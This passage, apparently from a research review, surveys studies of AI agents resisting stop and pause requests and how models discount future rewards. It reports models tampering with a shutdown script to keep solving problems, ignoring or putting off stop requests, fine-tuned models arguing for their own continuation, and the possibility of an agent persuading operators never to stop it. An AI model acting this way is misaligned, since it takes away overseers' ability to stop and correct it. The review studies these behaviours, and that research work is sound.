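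Without the signature system, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose towards the end of the recording instead. These figures are rough, because each tenth of the recording had only about 30 responses per model. On SWE-chat, where the requests came between 10% and 90% of the way through, the rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

DeepSeek comes closest to the pattern that steep discounting predicts. Between the first and last tenths of the recordings, its rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1% on SWE-bench and from 1.0% to 8.7% on Terminal-Bench. An agent that doesn't discount but grows more confident of success could produce the same figures. Position is also a poor measure of delay, because it was measured in messages rather than time or remaining work. An agent halfway through a recording might be one command from success or might have made no progress.

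To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the time until the reward while holding constant the agent's chance of success and its trust in the request. ShutdownMod doesn't do this, so its results don't identify a discount function for any of the seven models.

### Tampering with a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave models a chance to interfere with the shutdown itself, whereas the model in ShutdownMod could only obey or disobey. According to Thorstad, they asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, fetching each new problem with a command. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a script that shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

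The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on stopping AI agents, puts the total number of trials at more than 100,000 and reports that some models resisted in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

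Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) looked for the cause with a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They used a strict test, in which a model complied only if its very next action was to run the command that would shut it down. Each version of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,000 trials:

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
|---|---|
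| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The models o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three versions. When Gemini did not comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the maths or save its progress. The researchers concluded that the instructions were ambiguous because the user had asked for both the answers and the shutdown.

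The last two rows are the most informative about how much the models value future rewards. A patient agent with goals beyond the maths problems should mind a permanent wipe far more than a stop that only interrupts the maths. It should also mind being shut down after finishing, because it would lose all its later rewards. The models complied in both cases, as they would if they cared only about the current task. But the clear instruction to comply could have hidden a weaker concern for the future, and Gemini sometimes suggested in its reasoning that the whole situation was a test. Google DeepMind's team accepts that the models may still have a mild preference for self-preservation.

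A commenter on the article objected that theorists had predicted that agents would avoid shutdown to finish a task, and that clear instructions had outweighed this reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that the given task was enough to explain the behaviour, so the experiment offered no further evidence of a general tendency to stay on. Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being turned off doesn't assume a fear of death either. The experiment fits his argument, but only for goals that end with the current task.

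Thorstad accepts that these studies show some resistance in some situations, but he gives several reasons not to infer that AI systems will resist when their actions threaten a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and once the models were told to comply, most of the resistance came from Grok 4. He also points out that clearer instructions removed the resistance in the three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested.

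That caution is reasonable for catastrophes, but even harmless failures matter for ordinary pauses. ShutdownMod has since found such failures in several models on three kinds of work. The clearer instructions are also less reassuring for Grok 4, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test.

### A stop with a promise to resume

In all these experiments, the model receives an instruction to stop but no promise that it will resume. One ShutdownMod request comes close to describing a pause, since its stated reason is that an emergency is taking priority over the current task. But it also includes an order to terminate at once, and on Terminal-Bench most of the models that disobeyed the request called it suspicious.

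Other studies interrupt models that are meant to carry on afterwards, but they measure how well the models perform after the interruption rather than whether they resist it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) cuts off a model's reasoning at fixed fractions of its length and checks the accuracy of its answer. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) has users add, revise or withdraw instructions while an agent is working on a website, and finds that even capable agents often keep acting on outdated assumptions.

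*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests whether voice agents go back to reporting a result after a user pauses them. The five agents resumed 74% of reports after a pause, but only 49% after the user interrupted with a question. Realtime 2 resumed just 5% of the time after a pause, so pausing it in the middle of a report almost always meant losing the rest.

A more informative experiment would use the ShutdownMod method but vary how long the stop lasts. Suppose an agent is an hour from finishing a task, and the overseer promises to save its work. The table shows the share of the reward's value that different agents would lose (own illustration).

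| Agent | One-hour pause | One-week pause | Permanent stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 per hour | 1% | 82% | 100% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 per hour | 1% | 62% | 100% |
| Undiscounted, no deadline | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Undiscounted, deadline tomorrow | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An exponential or hyperbolic discounter that counted only its own working steps would match the third row. Researchers would also have to make sure the models believed the promise.

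### Asking models about money and time

Researchers have tried to measure models' time preferences more directly, usually by offering a choice between money now and more money later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) compared $1,000 now with larger sums one to 60 months away. For each delay, they found the later sum at which a model was indifferent between the two, which gives the model's discount for that delay. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's discounts closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit was worse. The main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

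*Utility Engineering* takes this as a sign that larger models care considerably about the distant future. The hyperbolic shape alone can't show that, because a hyperbolic discounter with a large k gives distant rewards little weight.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) estimated k from a standard questionnaire with 27 such choices. Their models had values below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. A reward delayed by 30 days loses 13% of its value at k = 0.005 and 28% at k = 0.013. An agent that discounted its own rewards at the models' rate would accept the Tuesday pause both in advance and on the day, because an agent in that example changes its mind only if k is above 0.875 (own illustration).

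*LLM economicus?* (2024) also fitted hyperbolic curves, but found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. Its models were older and its delays ran from one month to 50 years, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the payment for waiting rose or the delay shrank, so a fitted k means little for those models.

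The answers also depend on the prompt. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made a smaller model more biased towards the present and a larger one more patient. They also raised the relative odds of a model choosing a long-term option by a factor of about 3.4 by adjusting its internal activity while it was running.

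Some of these questions are about the user's rewards, not the model's. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), a user describes an offer of a smaller sum now or a larger one later and asks which to take. A model that gives good advice might recommend waiting for the larger sum and still rush to finish its own work.

Even a model's answers about its own preferences may not predict its actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 choice tests with behaviour in repeated games. Three models, including Qwen 3.8 27B, gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests but almost none in the games. The tests covered generosity, inequality and the environment rather than time, but there is no obvious reason to trust questionnaires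 about time more.

Abels and colleagues fit a discount factor to the games alongside other possible causes of the same choices. A model might contribute little to a shared fund because it discounts the later benefits, because it plans only one step ahead, or because it gives no weight to its partner's payoff. Inferring a discount factor from resistance to pauses would be difficult for the same reason.

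### Discounting during training

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a training discount factor of γ = 1 as standard. In many set-ups the model gets one reward at the end, for example for a correct answer, and with γ = 1 that reward counts in full however long the answer is. According to the survey, researchers have hardly explored using lower values to shorten answers, though Ayoub and colleagues have tried it.

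*SHAPE* (2026) splits the model's reasoning into segments and lowers the discount factor γ from 1 towards a fixed minimum as a segment gets longer. Longer segments therefore have to make more progress to be worth their length. A correct solution always earns more than an incorrect one, so the model can't gain by giving a short wrong answer.

Both methods discount rewards by how much output the model produces, not by how much calendar time passes. Ayoub and colleagues also capped answers at between 786 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the set of problems. This cap resembles a fixed lifetime, but a pause uses no tokens. A model that valued exactly what such training rewards would therefore be indifferent to a pause that preserved its work.

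But training doesn't guarantee that a model will value exactly that. The discount factor helps determine which outputs training reinforces, but many different preferences about time could lead to the same behaviour in the training tasks. If no training task includes a pause, an agent that minds calendar delay earns the same rewards as one that doesn't, so training can't favour one over the other. Models also learn from large amounts of human writing, which might be where their hyperbolic answers about money come from.

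The questionnaires have the opposite weakness, because their questions are about calendar time but the model has nothing to gain or lose by its answers. An overseer can't learn from either kind of evidence how much a deployed agent would give up to finish a task today instead of tomorrow.

### A trained rule can hide a time preference

Developers can also directly train a model's attitude to being stopped, without changing how it discounts rewards. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on example answers that treated continued operation as worth preserving. The models then argued against shutdown in new situations, citing lost context and unfinished work. One model, playing a help-desk assistant at a university that was moving its accounts to another system, argued clearly for its own continuation but didn't refuse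 or deceive anyone.

Developers could presumably use the same method to teach a model to accept pauses. In a made-up example, a model counts disobeying a pause request as a loss of 1,000 and any pause as a loss of at most 100. It accepts every pause, whatever its discount function. An overseer who saw perfect compliance couldn't tell whether the model assigned no loss to delay or a large loss that was still smaller than the loss from disobeying. The models that Cullen and colleagues trained with DReST raise a similar problem, because if a model has learned to choose at random between short and long runs, its choices reveal little about how it values time.

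The difference matters when a request falls outside the rule. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 always complied when it could check a signature. Without a signature to check, it ignored or put off 70% of the token-budget warnings and 4% of the requests from a human overseer. It may have doubted that the warnings were genuine, so these figures don't show that it is impatient. But near-perfect compliance under one set of conditions is a poor guide to what a model will do under another.

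A rule about obeying requests may also not cover what an agent does before any request arrives. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent could score as fully compliant in their tests by persuading its operator never to ask it to stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, finds a similar gap in two other studies of self-preservation, which tested how agents react to an immediate threat but not whether they act over a long period to prevent one. Patience would matter most for long-term prevention, because the agent would have to give something up now to avoid being stopped later.
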